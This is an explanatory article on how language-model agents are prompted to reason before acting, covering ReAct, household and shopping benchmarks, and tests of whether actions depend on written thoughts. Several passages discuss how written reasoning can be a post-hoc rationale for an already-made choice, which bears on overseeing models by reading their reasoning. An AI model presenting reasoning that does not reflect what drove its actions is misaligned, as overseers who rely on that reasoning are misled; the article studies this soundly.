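# Reasoning-based actions elicited from language models by prompting

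## What a reasoning-based action is and how it is elicited

A reasoning-based action is one that a language model takes after writing out its reasoning, and that depends on the content of that reasoning. A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It produces only text, but a developer can connect that text to a game, a simulated house, a website or software tools, so that when the model writes "open fridge", the simulated fridge opens. In 2022, researchers began to write prompts that lead such a model to write a few sentences of reasoning before its commands, and the commands often improved.

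It is much less clear how often the actions improved because of the content of the reasoning. This matters to engineers because every sentence of reasoning takes time and money, and it matters more to people who hope to supervise a model by reading its reasoning. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) states that an explanation is useful for oversight only if it reflects the computation that produced the action. A plausible story that the model composes around a choice it would have made anyway does not meet this condition.

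### The agent and its loop

In a language-model agent, a language model repeatedly receives an observation from an environment and replies with an action. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides such an agent into two parts, the model and a harness. The harness is ordinary code that assembles the prompt (all the text the model receives), reads the reply, carries out the action, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again.

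In a made-up example, an agent in a simulated house has to make tea with milk. It has read a note on the counter saying that the milk in the fridge is sour and that a fresh carton is in the pantry. The latest observation is that the kettle has boiled. The agent can open the fridge or go to the pantry. If the model writes "go to pantry", the harness executes the command and returns a new observation, a shelf with a carton on it. The full record of one attempt at the task is called a trajectory.

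*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes this loop in the notation of reinforcement learning. At step t the agent receives an observation o_t. Its context c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t) contains all observations and actions so far. The agent picks an action a_t from a set A according to a policy π(a_t | c_t), which gives the probability of each action in that context. *ReAct* enlarges the set of actions from A to Â = A ∪ L, where L is language, meaning any text. An element of L is called a thought. A thought doesn't change the environment or return an observation. It is only added to the context, so c_{t+1} = (c_t, thought). In the household game, however, the harness replies to a thought with "OK", as a trajectory in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025) shows.

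A thought can therefore affect the house only through later actions. The model first produces a thought z with probability π(z | c), and then an action a with probability π(a | c, z). The action depends on the thought if replacing z with a different thought z′, while keeping c fixed, changes the action probabilities. The notation doesn't guarantee this dependence. A policy may have the same action probabilities for every z, in which case its thoughts don't affect its actions, however sensible they seem.

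### Chain of thought, with and without examples

The technique behind these thoughts comes from work on answering questions. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, placed worked examples, called exemplars, in the prompt. Each exemplar had a question, a series of reasoning steps in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, and the answer. When a new question follows, the model continues the pattern. With eight exemplars, the largest models of the time solved more than twice as many of the school mathematics problems in a standard collection as with exemplars that gave only answers. Models with far fewer than about 100 billion parameters did not benefit, because they wrote fluent but illogical chains of thought.

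Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then dropped the exemplars. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write out its reasoning. To extract the answer, they used a second prompt containing the question, that reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is". Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on one set of arithmetic problems and from 10.4% to 40.7% on a harder set, but fell from 68.8% to 64.6% on one collection of common-sense questions.

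Both experiments elicited answers. Unlike an answer, an action changes what the agent observes next. Doing nothing can also be the right action, as it often is in the task Mendi and Bent study, where an assistant follows a group conversation and must either speak up or stay silent.

### Three criteria

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of reasoning-based action, and they use related terms differently. *Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents* (2025) uses "reasoning actions" for the thoughts themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) lists reasoning, acting and interacting as what agents do, which leaves open whether a particular action is based on reasoning. *Against Coercion* (2026) applies an older idea from philosophy, weak reasons-responsiveness, to language models. An agent has it if, in at least one other scenario, it would recognise a sufficient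 reason to act otherwise and would act on it. The tea-making agent passes this test if it would open the fridge in a house where the note said the fridge milk was fresh. It could pass without writing out any thoughts, because the test varies the situation rather than the thoughts.

A stricter line of research tests whether written reasoning is "faithful". *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) includes one such measure, adapted from a test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). It replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots and counts the reasoning as faithful if the model's answer changes. This measure does alter the text, but it defines faithfulness entirely by one rather blunt intervention.

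For comparing experiments on agents, a working distinction with three criteria is more useful. Each is stricter than the one before:

1. A thought precedes the action.
2. The thought recommends that action.
3. Changing what the thought says changes the action.

Suppose the tea-making agent writes "The milk in the fridge is sour, so I need the carton in the pantry", and then goes to the pantry. A reader can tell from the trajectory that the first two criteria hold, but not whether the third does.

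This is because the thought and the action have a common source. The note about the milk is in the context both when the model writes the thought and when it writes the command. The model may compute the command directly from the note, and would then go to the pantry whatever the thought was. Lanham and colleagues make the same point about answers, which may not depend on the reasoning sampled before them. When they cut chains of thought short, the share of answers that changed ranged from under 10% on easy science questions to over 60% on algebra word problems.

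An early inclination can also shape the thought. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations, and it usually predicted whether the model would call a tool before the model had written any reasoning. When they pushed the activations towards the opposite choice, many actions flipped, and the written reasoning often argued for the new action. Under those conditions, agreement between thought and action is weak evidence that the thought led to the action. However, the experiment does not by itself show that the third criterion fails, because the push affected both the thought and the action, and an early inclination could still influence the action through the written reasoning.

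When the prompt includes exemplars, imitation is a more mundane explanation for the agreement between thoughts and actions. Bhambri and colleagues point out that the thoughts in the original household exemplars reveal the next command. For example, the command to take a spray bottle follows a thought that the agent has found the bottle and needs to take it next. A model that imitates this format will produce thoughts that match its actions, so imitation is enough to satisfy the second criterion.

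The third criterion requires the action to change in the way the new text implies, because an intervention can also change the action simply by disturbing the model. Dependence comes in degrees, so a thought may only raise the probability of a command from 0.6 to 0.9. Failing the criterion is not necessarily a defect. If the right command is obvious from the context, an agent that gives it regardless of what it has just written may be safer. A thought that meets the criterion may still be an incomplete account of the action, because it can leave out other influences.

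### Ways to elicit a thought

The original method for agents puts thoughts in the prompt's exemplars. Yao and colleagues had people solve a few tasks and write down their thoughts along with their actions, then put one to six of these trajectories in the prompt. For factual questions, the exemplars have a thought before every action. Household games can need many actions, so their exemplars include thoughts only at a few useful points, and the model's output determines where new ones occur. The method relies on the model having been trained on a great deal of text. The space of possible thoughts, L, is unlimited, so a system starting from nothing would have little hope of learning which thoughts help. The drawback is that the exemplars supply content as well as format, as in the spray bottle example.

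An instruction gives the model less guidance than worked examples do. It may be "Let's think step by step", the sentence used by Kojima and colleagues, or a request to consider the situation and then give one command. The model has to decide what its reasoning should cover. The command can appear anywhere in the reply, so experimenters still often use a second prompt to extract it.

Experimenters can also fix the number of reasoning steps, for example by requesting exactly five before the action. This lets them vary the amount of reasoning, though a model can easily spread the content of two steps over five.

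In reflection, the model drafts an action, comments on it, and then gives a final action. According to *Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents* (2025), a pretrained model is unlikely to recognise errors in its earlier reasoning without reflection or a similar technique. The draft makes it harder to tell whether the final action depends on the comments, because the comments may simply defend the draft. But the draft also records what the model would have done without them. If the final action differs from the draft far more often than two independent drafts differ from each other, something after the draft has changed the action.

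Many current models don't need such prompting because their developers have trained them, largely with reinforcement learning, to write reasoning before they reply. A setting often turns this native thinking on or off, or increases the amount. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, has such a switch, and several of the most informative experiments use it because the weights stay the same in both conditions. Mendi and Bent give the model identical instructions each time and change only the switch.

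With Qwen3, the prompt still literally elicits the thought, because the switch for thinking belongs to the chat template, the script that lays out a conversation as the single stretch of text that the model reads. With thinking off, the template inserts an empty thought block that is already closed, and the model continues with its reply. With thinking on, the template leaves out the block and the model writes one. The text in the context therefore still determines whether a thought appears, but the tendency to write one, which exemplars used to supply, is now in the weights. This tendency makes a difference. Mendi and Bent also tried a small Llama model with no native thinking and no training to follow instructions, and it kept to the requested reasoning format only 24% of the time. With closed models, the user sees a setting and usually cannot check whether it reaches the model as text,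 so "elicited by the prompt" then means little more than "requested at the time of use".

Turning on native thinking can change several things at once. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) tests models on planning questions with and without thinking, using the same system prompt. But the thinking condition also has reasoning in its exemplars, different sampling parameters and an extra turn to extract the answer. This may well be the fairest way to get each mode's best performance, but it is a poor way to find out what the thinking contributed.

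### Controls

The oldest control is the no-thought condition, in which the model gives its action directly. Yao and colleagues removed the thoughts from the prompt's examples, leaving the actions and observations, and found that the version with thoughts did better in both of their interactive environments. Such a gap shows that writing thoughts makes a difference, but it cannot show that their content does, because the two conditions also differ in length, format and the amount of computation before the action.

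Turning on thinking can change a model's policy, not just add written reasons to it. In Mendi and Bent's conversation task, Qwen3-8B without thinking spoke at nearly every opportunity, including 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With thinking, that figure fell to 23.2%, but the model's main error became staying silent too often: it missed 57.9% of the moments when it should have spoken, up from 2.6%.

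A placebo thought is a sentence in an exemplar that contains no information about the task. Bhambri and colleagues replaced the guidance in their exemplars with advice to take a deep breath and work step by step. If the model performs as well with the placebo, its performance did not depend on that guidance. The test is weaker evidence about the thoughts the model then writes itself, because the substitution is made only in the exemplars. The placebo may also have an effect of its own, since its wording closely resembles the sentence Kojima and colleagues used to raise arithmetic accuracy more than fourfold.

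Filler of equal length has even less content. Wei and colleagues had their models write rows of dots before the answer, and accuracy stayed near the level without a chain of thought. Putting the reasoning after the answer gave the same result. Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots, up to the length of the longest chain of thought, and found no gain. Results like these count against the idea that the extra tokens help merely by allowing more computation. The weakness of filler is that long rows of dots are rare in training data, and on some tasks accuracy dropped slightly as the rows grew. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* prefers a single "..." because other work found that repeated filler gives less reliable measurements, but this no longer matches the length of the reasoning.

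Cutting a model's reasoning off partway can overstate how much its decisions depend on the content, because breaking the format also changes decisions. Mendi and Bent found that many decisions changed when they cut thoughts off, but even more changed when they replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length. The broken format was pushing the model back towards its habit of always speaking. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions closer to those made with the full thought than filler did, and that difference is a better estimate of the content's effect. They judge the effect modest but reliable.

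The swap test is the most direct test of the third criterion. The experimenter replaces a thought with one written for a different situation, leaves the history unchanged, and observes whether the action follows the thought or the history. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, do this in a small file system where files may be locked. They make two copies of a prompt that differ only in the lock of one file, let the model reason about each, and swap the reasoning. For locks that never changed, the action followed the swapped-in reasoning. Using such similar prompts helps because reasoning from an unrelated episode, which they also try, is fluent and on topic but wrong in many places, so a change in the action is hard to trace to any one claim.

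If an agent acts on a thought swapped into its reasoning, this shows that the text can direct the action. It doesn't show how the model arrived at its own reasoning, and the agent would not normally have written a thought that contradicts the visible history. If the action doesn't follow the new thought, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may ignore its thoughts, or it may check them against the history and overrule the false one.

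Experimenters use forced actions to study when a model settles on a choice. They make the model give an action before it has reasoned, or end its thought partway and demand one. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, do this at many points along each thought in a grid world with four possible moves, and record the probability of each move. They define commitment as the earliest point after which the preferred move no longer changes, and it typically came about halfway through the text. This does not show that the text caused the preference, since the preference might firm up alongside the words, and interrupting a model mid-thought puts it in an unusual position. To test whether the text affects the choice, Okcu and colleagues transplant pieces of reasoning between decisions. They also append a sentence recommending another move and compare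 its effect with that of a neutral sentence, in case any interruption would shift the choice.

The last control tests whether later actions rely on old thoughts, which may stay in the prompt as notes over a long trajectory, by removing those thoughts. It does not test the effect of the thought the agent is currently writing. Experimenters can remove old thoughts by accident, because the chat templates of Qwen3 and its successor Qwen3.5 strip earlier thought blocks by default. They can also leave some reasoning behind. Mouseli and Moayedi found that 72% of turns for one model and 83% for the other contained a short note of reasoning outside the thought block, which the default setting keeps.

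### The tea decision under two controls

A second house is identical to the first except that, according to its note, the pantry carton is sour and the fridge milk is fresh. There the agent writes "The carton in the pantry is sour, so I will use the milk in the fridge." For the swap test, the experimenter inserts this thought into a run in the first house, where the note still warns against the fridge. For the no-thought condition, the agent in the first house must give its command immediately, without writing a thought. The invented figures below show how often in 100 runs each of two different agents goes to the pantry, the correct choice in the first house.

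| | Own thought | No thought | Thought from the second house |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 96 | 91 | 14 |
| Second agent | 96 | 58 | 93 |

Given its own thought, each agent meets the first two criteria nearly every time, and their trajectories look alike. The swap shows that the first agent acts on whatever thought it is given, even one that contradicts the note on the counter. Its action is therefore reasoning-based by the third criterion, but this also means that one false sentence in the thought can lead it to the sour milk. An experimenter who ran only the no-thought condition would miss this and conclude that reasoning hardly matters to the first agent, because it does almost as well without a thought.

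The second agent gains far more from thinking, yet the borrowed thought barely changes what it does. Perhaps the gain comes from the format or the extra computation rather than the content of the thought. Or perhaps writing about the milk at all draws the agent's attention back to the note, which it then follows over its own stated conclusion. Replacing the thought with dots of equal length would help to tell these explanations apart. If the agent still reached the pantry in about 95 runs, the content would not be contributing to the gain. If it fell back to 58, some of the content would matter, though not because the agent acts on its stated conclusion, "so I need the carton in the pantry."

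## ReAct in household and shopping tasks

The practice of running an agent with and without thoughts comes largely from experiments by Yao and colleagues in 2022 with PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. They called their method ReAct, from "reason" and "act". The model is long out of date and the scores are now of historical interest, but later researchers kept the experimental design and often the tasks.

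### Planners that came before

Earlier that year, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, tested whether a language model could plan housework from what it had already learned. They gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model, one worked example and the name of a new task, such as "make breakfast", and it wrote a list of steps. Human judges rated 78% of the plans correct, compared with 70% of plans that people had written in the household simulator's restricted command language. But the simulator could execute only 8% of GPT-3's plans, because the model wrote steps such as "microwave the chocolate milk", for which there was no command. The researchers then had each step replaced, as the model wrote it, with the most similar of 47,522 permitted actions. This made 73% of the plans executable but lowered the share judged correct to 66%. The model received no observations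 from the house, so it could not adapt a plan to what was there.

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) introduced SayCan, which uses a language model to choose actions for a real robot in an office kitchen. The robot has a fixed set of skills with short descriptions, such as "find a sponge". For each description ℓ, the language model estimates p(ℓ | i), the probability that ℓ is the right next step for the user's instruction i. A separately trained value function estimates p(c | s, ℓ), the probability that the robot would complete the skill from its current state s. The robot executes the skill with the highest product, p(c | s, ℓ) · p(ℓ | i), adds it to the plan and repeats the calculation. Over 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct plan 84% of the time and the robot carried it out 74% of the time. Without the value function, only 67% of plans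 were correct. The language model gets no feedback on what happened, so if the robot drops the sponge, the plan in the prompt still lists the sponge as picked up.

*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia et al., 2022) addresses this problem by adding feedback to the prompt after each skill, such as whether it succeeded and which objects are in view. In 120 kitchen trials, the success rate rose from 30.8% with SayCan to 60.4%. Much of the difference came from trials in which the experimenters deliberately made a skill fail, where SayCan rarely recovered. However, the model sometimes ignored the feedback and proposed skills involving objects that weren't there.

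According to Yao and colleagues, earlier systems such as SayCan and Inner Monologue did not reason about high-level goals or keep a working memory to support action. SayCan's model predicts actions directly, and the "monologue" in Inner Monologue consists of observations and statements of what remains to be done. Yao and colleagues describe ReAct as the first system to combine reasoning and action in a closed loop with an environment.

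Having a model write thoughts before acting was not entirely new with ReAct. In one variant of SayCan, the model writes an explanation before it scores the skills. Asked for a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine, it wrote that it would bring the lime soda, and then planned to do so. Ahn and colleagues illustrate this variant with a few successful runs. One tabletop version of Inner Monologue also used chain of thought, to keep the goals the model inferred consistent with those the robot had achieved. ReAct's more lasting contribution was to compare the same agent with and without thoughts on several kinds of task.

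### Building the prompts

Two of the four tasks involve acting in a simulated world. The household games come from *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), which made text versions of simulated kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms. The six types of task are putting an object somewhere, doing the same with two objects, examining an object under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it away. The agent reads a list of the furniture and types commands such as "open fridge 1". If a command fails, the agent sees only "Nothing happens", with no reason given. A house can have more than 50 locations, and the test set has 134 games in rooms that do not appear in the training set. ALFWorld is still used as a test environment, for example in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026).

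The shopping tasks come from *WebShop* (2022), which introduced a simulated online shop with automatic scoring and real listings for 1.18 million products. An instruction might ask for a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under 140 dollars. The agent searches, opens product pages, selects options and buys. Yao and colleagues tested on 500 instructions. A purchase succeeds only if it meets every requirement, but it also receives a partial score for the share of requested attributes it covers.

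The other two tasks, HotpotQA and Fever, are about facts. In HotpotQA, the agent answers questions that require information from two or more Wikipedia passages. In Fever, it classifies claims as supported, refuted or undecidable from the available information. For both tasks, it can search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer.

Yao and colleagues picked six HotpotQA and three Fever training examples at random and wrote a densely annotated trajectory for each. For ALFWorld, they annotated three trajectories per task type with sparser thoughts, which break down the goal, note when a part is complete, choose the next part, or use common sense to guess where an object might be. Each ALFWorld prompt contained two of the three trajectories, giving six possible prompts per task type when different orders are counted separately. The WebShop prompt had a single trajectory,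 for buying a deodorant.

The no-thought prompts are these same trajectories with the thoughts deleted, so neither condition benefits from better examples. But the deletion also shortens the prompt and removes information, since a thought such as "a lettuce is more likely to be in the fridge" explains why the next command is to go there. At least one deletion seems to have been incomplete, because the printed no-thought prompt for the cleaning tasks still has a thought after the agent has washed a lettuce. If that line was also in the prompt used for the experiment, this control was not entirely free of thoughts.

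### A game with a knife

Yao and colleagues show how PaLM-540B played one ALFWorld game under different prompts. The task was to put a clean knife on a countertop.

With the ReAct prompt, the model began with two thoughts. In the first, it divided the task into finding a knife, cleaning it at the sink and putting it on a countertop. In the second, it listed places where a knife might be, starting with the cabinets, drawers and countertops, and proposed to check them one by one. It then visited six cabinets, three drawers and two countertops, in that order, and found a knife on the second countertop. It wrote "Now I find a knife (1). Next, I need to take it", and took it. In another thought, it chose the sink as its next destination. It went there, washed the knife, wrote that it now had to put the knife on a countertop, and did so. The game took sixteen actions and five thoughts.

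The no-thought agent found the knife much faster, because it went straight to the countertops and saw the knife on its second move. Then it returned to the first countertop and tried to clean the knife there, without going to the sink. The reply was "Nothing happens". It went to the other countertops, tried to pick up a second knife, came back and issued the same cleaning command, then repeated this circuit until the record ends.

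Thoughts therefore did not help with the search in this game, and may have hurt. The ReAct agent's list put cabinets and drawers before countertops, and the agent followed that order without opening the closed ones, so it learned nothing from "checking" them. Thoughts seem to have helped after the agent had the knife, when it had to remember to visit the sink. Yao and colleagues similarly conclude that without thoughts, the model often loses track of its subgoals or the state of the house.

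Greedy decoding may also have caused the loop. All the prompted agents used it, so the model always picked the most probable next token. Shridhar and colleagues had already noticed that a deterministic agent tends to repeat a failed command, because "Nothing happens" gives it no new information. They had their own agent generate alternative commands after a failure. A thought can break a loop by changing the context, but a little randomness might also break it, and the comparison with the no-thought agent cannot separate the two effects.

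Yao and colleagues wrote a third kind of prompt, modelled on Inner Monologue. It has more thoughts than the ReAct prompt, but they only restate the current goal or subgoal, without noting that a subgoal is complete, working out what comes next, or guessing where objects might be. In the knife game, this agent wrote "I need to find a clean knife", picked up the unwashed knife and put it on the countertop. It then kept trying to put down a knife it was no longer holding. Yao and colleagues suggest that the wording of the thought led the model to treat the knife as already clean. If so, the action depended on the thought and failed because of it.

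### Results with PaLM-540B

The table gives success rates in per cent for ALFWorld and WebShop, exact matches with the reference answer for HotpotQA, and accuracy for Fever. The ALFWorld figures are for the best of the six prompts in each condition.

| | Thoughts and actions | Actions only | Other comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 71 | 45 | 53 (Inner Monologue style) |
| WebShop | 40.0 | 30.1 | 29.1 (trained by imitation) |
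| HotpotQA | 27.4 | 25.7 | 29.4 (chain of thought alone) |
| Fever | 60.9 | 58.9 | 56.3 (chain of thought alone) |

On ALFWorld, even the worst ReAct prompt succeeded on 48% of tasks, more than the best prompt without thoughts. Shridhar and colleagues' agent BUTLER reached 37% after training on about 100,000 expert trajectories for each task type.

The choice of examples in the prompt mattered nearly as much as the thoughts did. The best and worst ReAct prompts differed by 23 percentage points in success rate, although they varied only in which two of three trajectories they contained and in what order, so averages are more informative than the best results. ReAct's average success rate was 57%. Across the six matched pairs of prompts, adding thoughts raised the success rate by 33% to 90% in relative terms, and by 62% on average, which implies that prompts without thoughts typically succeeded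 about 35% of the time.

The breakdown by task type suggests that ReAct's advantage would be smaller for an engineer who is free to tune the prompts. The no-thought figures for the six types, weighted by the number of games, average 64% rather than 45%, so each is probably the best score that any prompt achieved on that type. The ReAct figures average about 76%. If so, choosing a prompt for each type would shrink the gap from 26 points to about 12.

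The Inner Monologue-style prompt is the most interesting control for whether the content of thoughts matters, because its agent writes more thoughts than ReAct's. It averaged 48%, nine points below ReAct, so ReAct's advantage can't come from writing more. The largest difference was in the tasks with a lamp, where ReAct averaged 55% and the other prompt 23%. This fits the explanation that guesses about where to look are useful. In the cleaning tasks, however, the Inner Monologue style did much better, with 59% against ReAct's 39%. The printed example of ReAct succeeding where the other prompt failed is a knife game from the cleaning tasks, so it isn't representative of that category.

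These comparisons changed only the exemplars, so they are weaker evidence about the thoughts PaLM wrote during the tasks. Bhambri and colleagues later repeated the household tasks with other changes to the exemplars.

On WebShop, the agent without thoughts performed about as well as a system trained on 1,012 human trajectories, and adding thoughts raised its success rate by ten percentage points. The average partial score rose less, from 62.3 to 66.6, so much of the benefit may have come from meeting the last requirement. Human experts succeeded 59.6% of the time.

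One printed shopping example shows both the benefit of written thoughts and its limits. The instruction asked for a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for under 50 dollars. The no-thought agent opened the first search result, a pack of strawberry banana crisps for 85 dollars, and bought it. The ReAct agent wrote that the first two results did not match, opened the third and found an apple cinnamon option. In its next thought it approved the "pack of 6", but it then clicked on the pack of sixteen, as the instruction required, and received full marks. It presumably chose the right size because the instruction was still in its context, and a prediction based on the thought alone would have been wrong.

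### Questions, claims and labelled failures

On HotpotQA and Fever, adding thoughts to actions raised scores by only about two points. On HotpotQA, ReAct scored slightly below the 28.7 that PaLM got by answering immediately, without reasoning or searching. These runs were short, with fewer than 1% of the HotpotQA trajectories with correct answers taking seven steps. Thoughts may have helped less here because there was much less to keep track of than in a house with many cupboards.

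The best prompting results came from switching between methods. One version used ReAct first and, if it had not answered within a set number of steps, took the majority answer from 21 independently sampled chains of thought. It scored 35.1 on HotpotQA. The reverse order, which used ReAct only when the chains of thought disagreed too much, scored 64.6 on Fever. Systems trained specifically for these datasets scored much higher, with 67.5 on HotpotQA and 89.5 on Fever.

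Yao and colleagues read 200 HotpotQA trajectories to find the causes of failure, taking 50 correct and 50 incorrect ones each from ReAct and chain of thought. They attributed 47% of ReAct's failures to reasoning errors, 23% to searches that returned nothing useful, and 29% to correct answers that did not match the reference wording. They found no ReAct failures due to invented facts. With chain of thought, which cannot look anything up, invented facts accounted for 56% of failures and reasoning errors for 16%.

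The category of reasoning errors includes a pattern specific to ReAct, in which the model keeps repeating the same thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues suspect that greedy decoding causes this too. The thoughts and actions in such a loop may agree perfectly, so a high rate of agreement would be a poor sign of useful reasoning.

They also checked the successes, and found false reasoning or facts behind 6% of ReAct's correct answers and 14% of those from chain of thought. In one example, ReAct had to say which board game came out first, San Marco or About Time. The agent read about a district of Venice called San Marco, found no page for About Time, wrote that About Time was a 2013 film, and concluded that San Marco came first, which was correct. The thought recommends that answer, and the answer may well depend on it, but the reasoning is about a district and a film instead of the two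 games.

### Editing a thought

Yao and colleagues came closest to testing whether actions follow thoughts in a demonstration where a person edited the agent's thoughts. In an ALFWorld task about a keychain, the agent wrote a thought containing a false statement and then failed the task. When a person deleted the false sentence from that thought, at step 17, and added hints to another at step 23, the agent produced sensible thoughts and actions and completed the task. In a summary for Google's research blog, they present this as a new way for people to work with a model, since editing two thoughts is much less work than typing dozens of commands.

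This is an early test similar to the swap test. The person edited a thought but left the observations unchanged, and the model's later actions changed in the direction of the edit. This is better evidence that the actions depend on the thoughts than any of the success rates, because the person changed a thought the model itself had written during the task.

The editing demonstration is also a single example, chosen to illustrate a possibility. The edits supplied correct guidance, so the agent's thoughts matched the real state of the house, whereas in a swap test the two would conflict. There was also no neutral edit for comparison, and an agent stuck on a wrong belief might recover after almost any disturbance. Yao and colleagues left a systematic study to future work.

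### Smaller models and fine-tuning

Whether ReAct prompts helped depended on the model. Yao and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA experiment with the 8-billion and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM, comparing four kinds of prompt: answer only, chain of thought, actions only, and ReAct. ReAct performed worst at both sizes. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning to both reason and act from a handful of examples. A small model has to imitate the format, use the search tool and write something sensible in each thought, and an error in any of these can make the run fail.

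Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, reversed the order and made ReAct the best of the four methods. Yao and colleagues collected 3,000 ReAct trajectories that had ended in a correct answer and trained the smaller models to reproduce the thoughts, actions and observations. They did the same for the other three methods. With ReAct, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model outperformed every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model outperformed every prompting method on PaLM-540B.

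Much of this gain seems to come from learning to search, since fine-tuning on actions alone also did far better than fine-tuning on answers or chains of thought. Yao and colleagues argue that the latter two teach a model to memorise facts, some of them false, whereas searching is a skill that carries over to new questions. The selection rule kept trajectories with correct answers, whether or not the thoughts had contributed, so a model could learn from them to write plausible thoughts beside actions it would have taken anyway.

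The method also transferred to another large model. An instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 won 78.4% of the ALFWorld games using the prompts that had worked best for PaLM, which won 70.9% with them.

### Criticising a plan before acting

A ReAct agent normally acts on its first idea. Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023), in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, added a form of reflection called recursive criticism and improvement (RCI). RCI first prompts the model to find problems with its draft, then prompts it to write a better version.

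They applied this to MiniWoB++, a collection of small simulated web pages with tasks such as ticking boxes, forwarding an email or deleting a file through a terminal. The model writes a plan for the whole task, criticizes it in writing, and then writes an improved plan. At each step it proposes an action that follows the plan, then revises the action to fit what is on the page, turning "click on the email from Bob" into a click on a particular element. It revises the action again if the command is not in a form the computer accepts. It doesn't write a criticism before revising an action, so it states no reason for the change.

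RCI came second among the systems compared on 55 tasks, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as its main models and two or three demonstrations per task. The top system, CC-Net, was trained on 2.4 million human demonstrations and with reinforcement learning. In some tasks, CC-Net could also choose what to type from a prepared list. Without that list, it was 6% behind RCI.

Kim and colleagues removed the stages one at a time, and each removal lowered the success rate by a similar amount overall. This shows that the stages help, but it doesn't show that criticism helps, because the test of the planning stage removed the plan along with its criticism. In the simplest tasks, dropping the final revision cut the success rate by 60%, which suggests that a good part of RCI's benefit there came from getting commands into an acceptable form.

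Kim and colleagues' experiments on arithmetic and common-sense questions give more reason for caution. RCI raised accuracy on all eight sets of questions, for example from 78% to 85% on school mathematics problems, but the procedure stopped revising as soon as the answer matched the correct one. When they removed this check, RCI only equalled plain prompting on half of the sets and did worse on the rest. The model had wrongly criticised correct answers and then changed them.

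## The ReAct tasks repeated with altered prompts

ReAct's advantage over acting without thoughts did not carry over reliably to newer models. In 2024, Bhambri and colleagues reran the household and shopping tasks on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, using the original code. One version of GPT-4 won 70% of the household games without thoughts and only 26.7% with them. They also altered the exemplars in twelve ways to test which parts of the prompt matter. They conclude that an agent succeeds because the exemplars closely resemble the task, and that the thoughts contribute very little. The evidence is mixed, partly because some of the changes removed more than intended.

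### Twelve changes to the exemplars

Bhambri and colleagues asked whether ReAct's results depend on spreading the thoughts among the actions, on what the thoughts contain, and on how similar the exemplars are to the new task.

One variation tested the position of the thoughts by combining all of an exemplar's thoughts into a single one at the start. Because the agent can't yet know where anything is, "Now I find a spraybottle" became "Once I find a spraybottle". In an anonymised version, the thought described finding "the object" and putting it in "the desired location", without naming either.

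Four changes concerned content. One reversed the order of the sentences, so that "I need to take the apple" came before "Now I find an apple". Another replaced every thought with placebo advice to take a deep breath. The other two added failed commands, such as putting down an apple that the agent isn't holding. Only one of these included a thought explaining each failure, such as "Nothing happens because I do not have apple 3".

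The remaining six made the exemplars less like the task, or at least different from the originals. Bhambri and colleagues replaced names with synonyms (a fridge became a refrigerator, a cabinet a cupboard), while the game kept the old names. They changed the goal location and added pointless repeat visits. They also wrote exemplars in which the agent walks straight to the garbage can where the apple is. In other prompts, they took one or both of the two exemplars from other types of task, or used six exemplars, one from each type.

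The table gives the percentage of ALFWorld games won.

| Exemplars | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4-0613 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thoughts | 34.3 | 44 | – | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| Thoughts gathered at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 40.0 | 50 |
| Gathered and anonymised | 41 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 26.6 | 46.6 |
| Sentences reordered | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
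| Placebo thoughts | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Failed commands | 43.3 | 47 | 50 | 60 | 53.3 |
| Failed commands, explained | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 50 |
| Other goal location, repeated steps | 30 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 46.6 |
| Shortest path | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50 | 53.3 | 43.3 |
| One exemplar of each type | 32 | too long | 23.3 | 23.3 | 50 |
| One exemplar of another type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 20 | 60 |
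| Both exemplars of another type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

The GPT-3.5 models played all 134 test games. GPT-4 and Claude played only 60, ten of each type, to save money, so GPT-4-0613's two headline figures correspond to 42 and 16 wins. That gap is too wide to be chance, but Claude's advantage with ReAct, 34 wins against 26, could well be. The confidence intervals in the appendix match samples of 100 games, so they are too narrow for GPT-4 and Claude.

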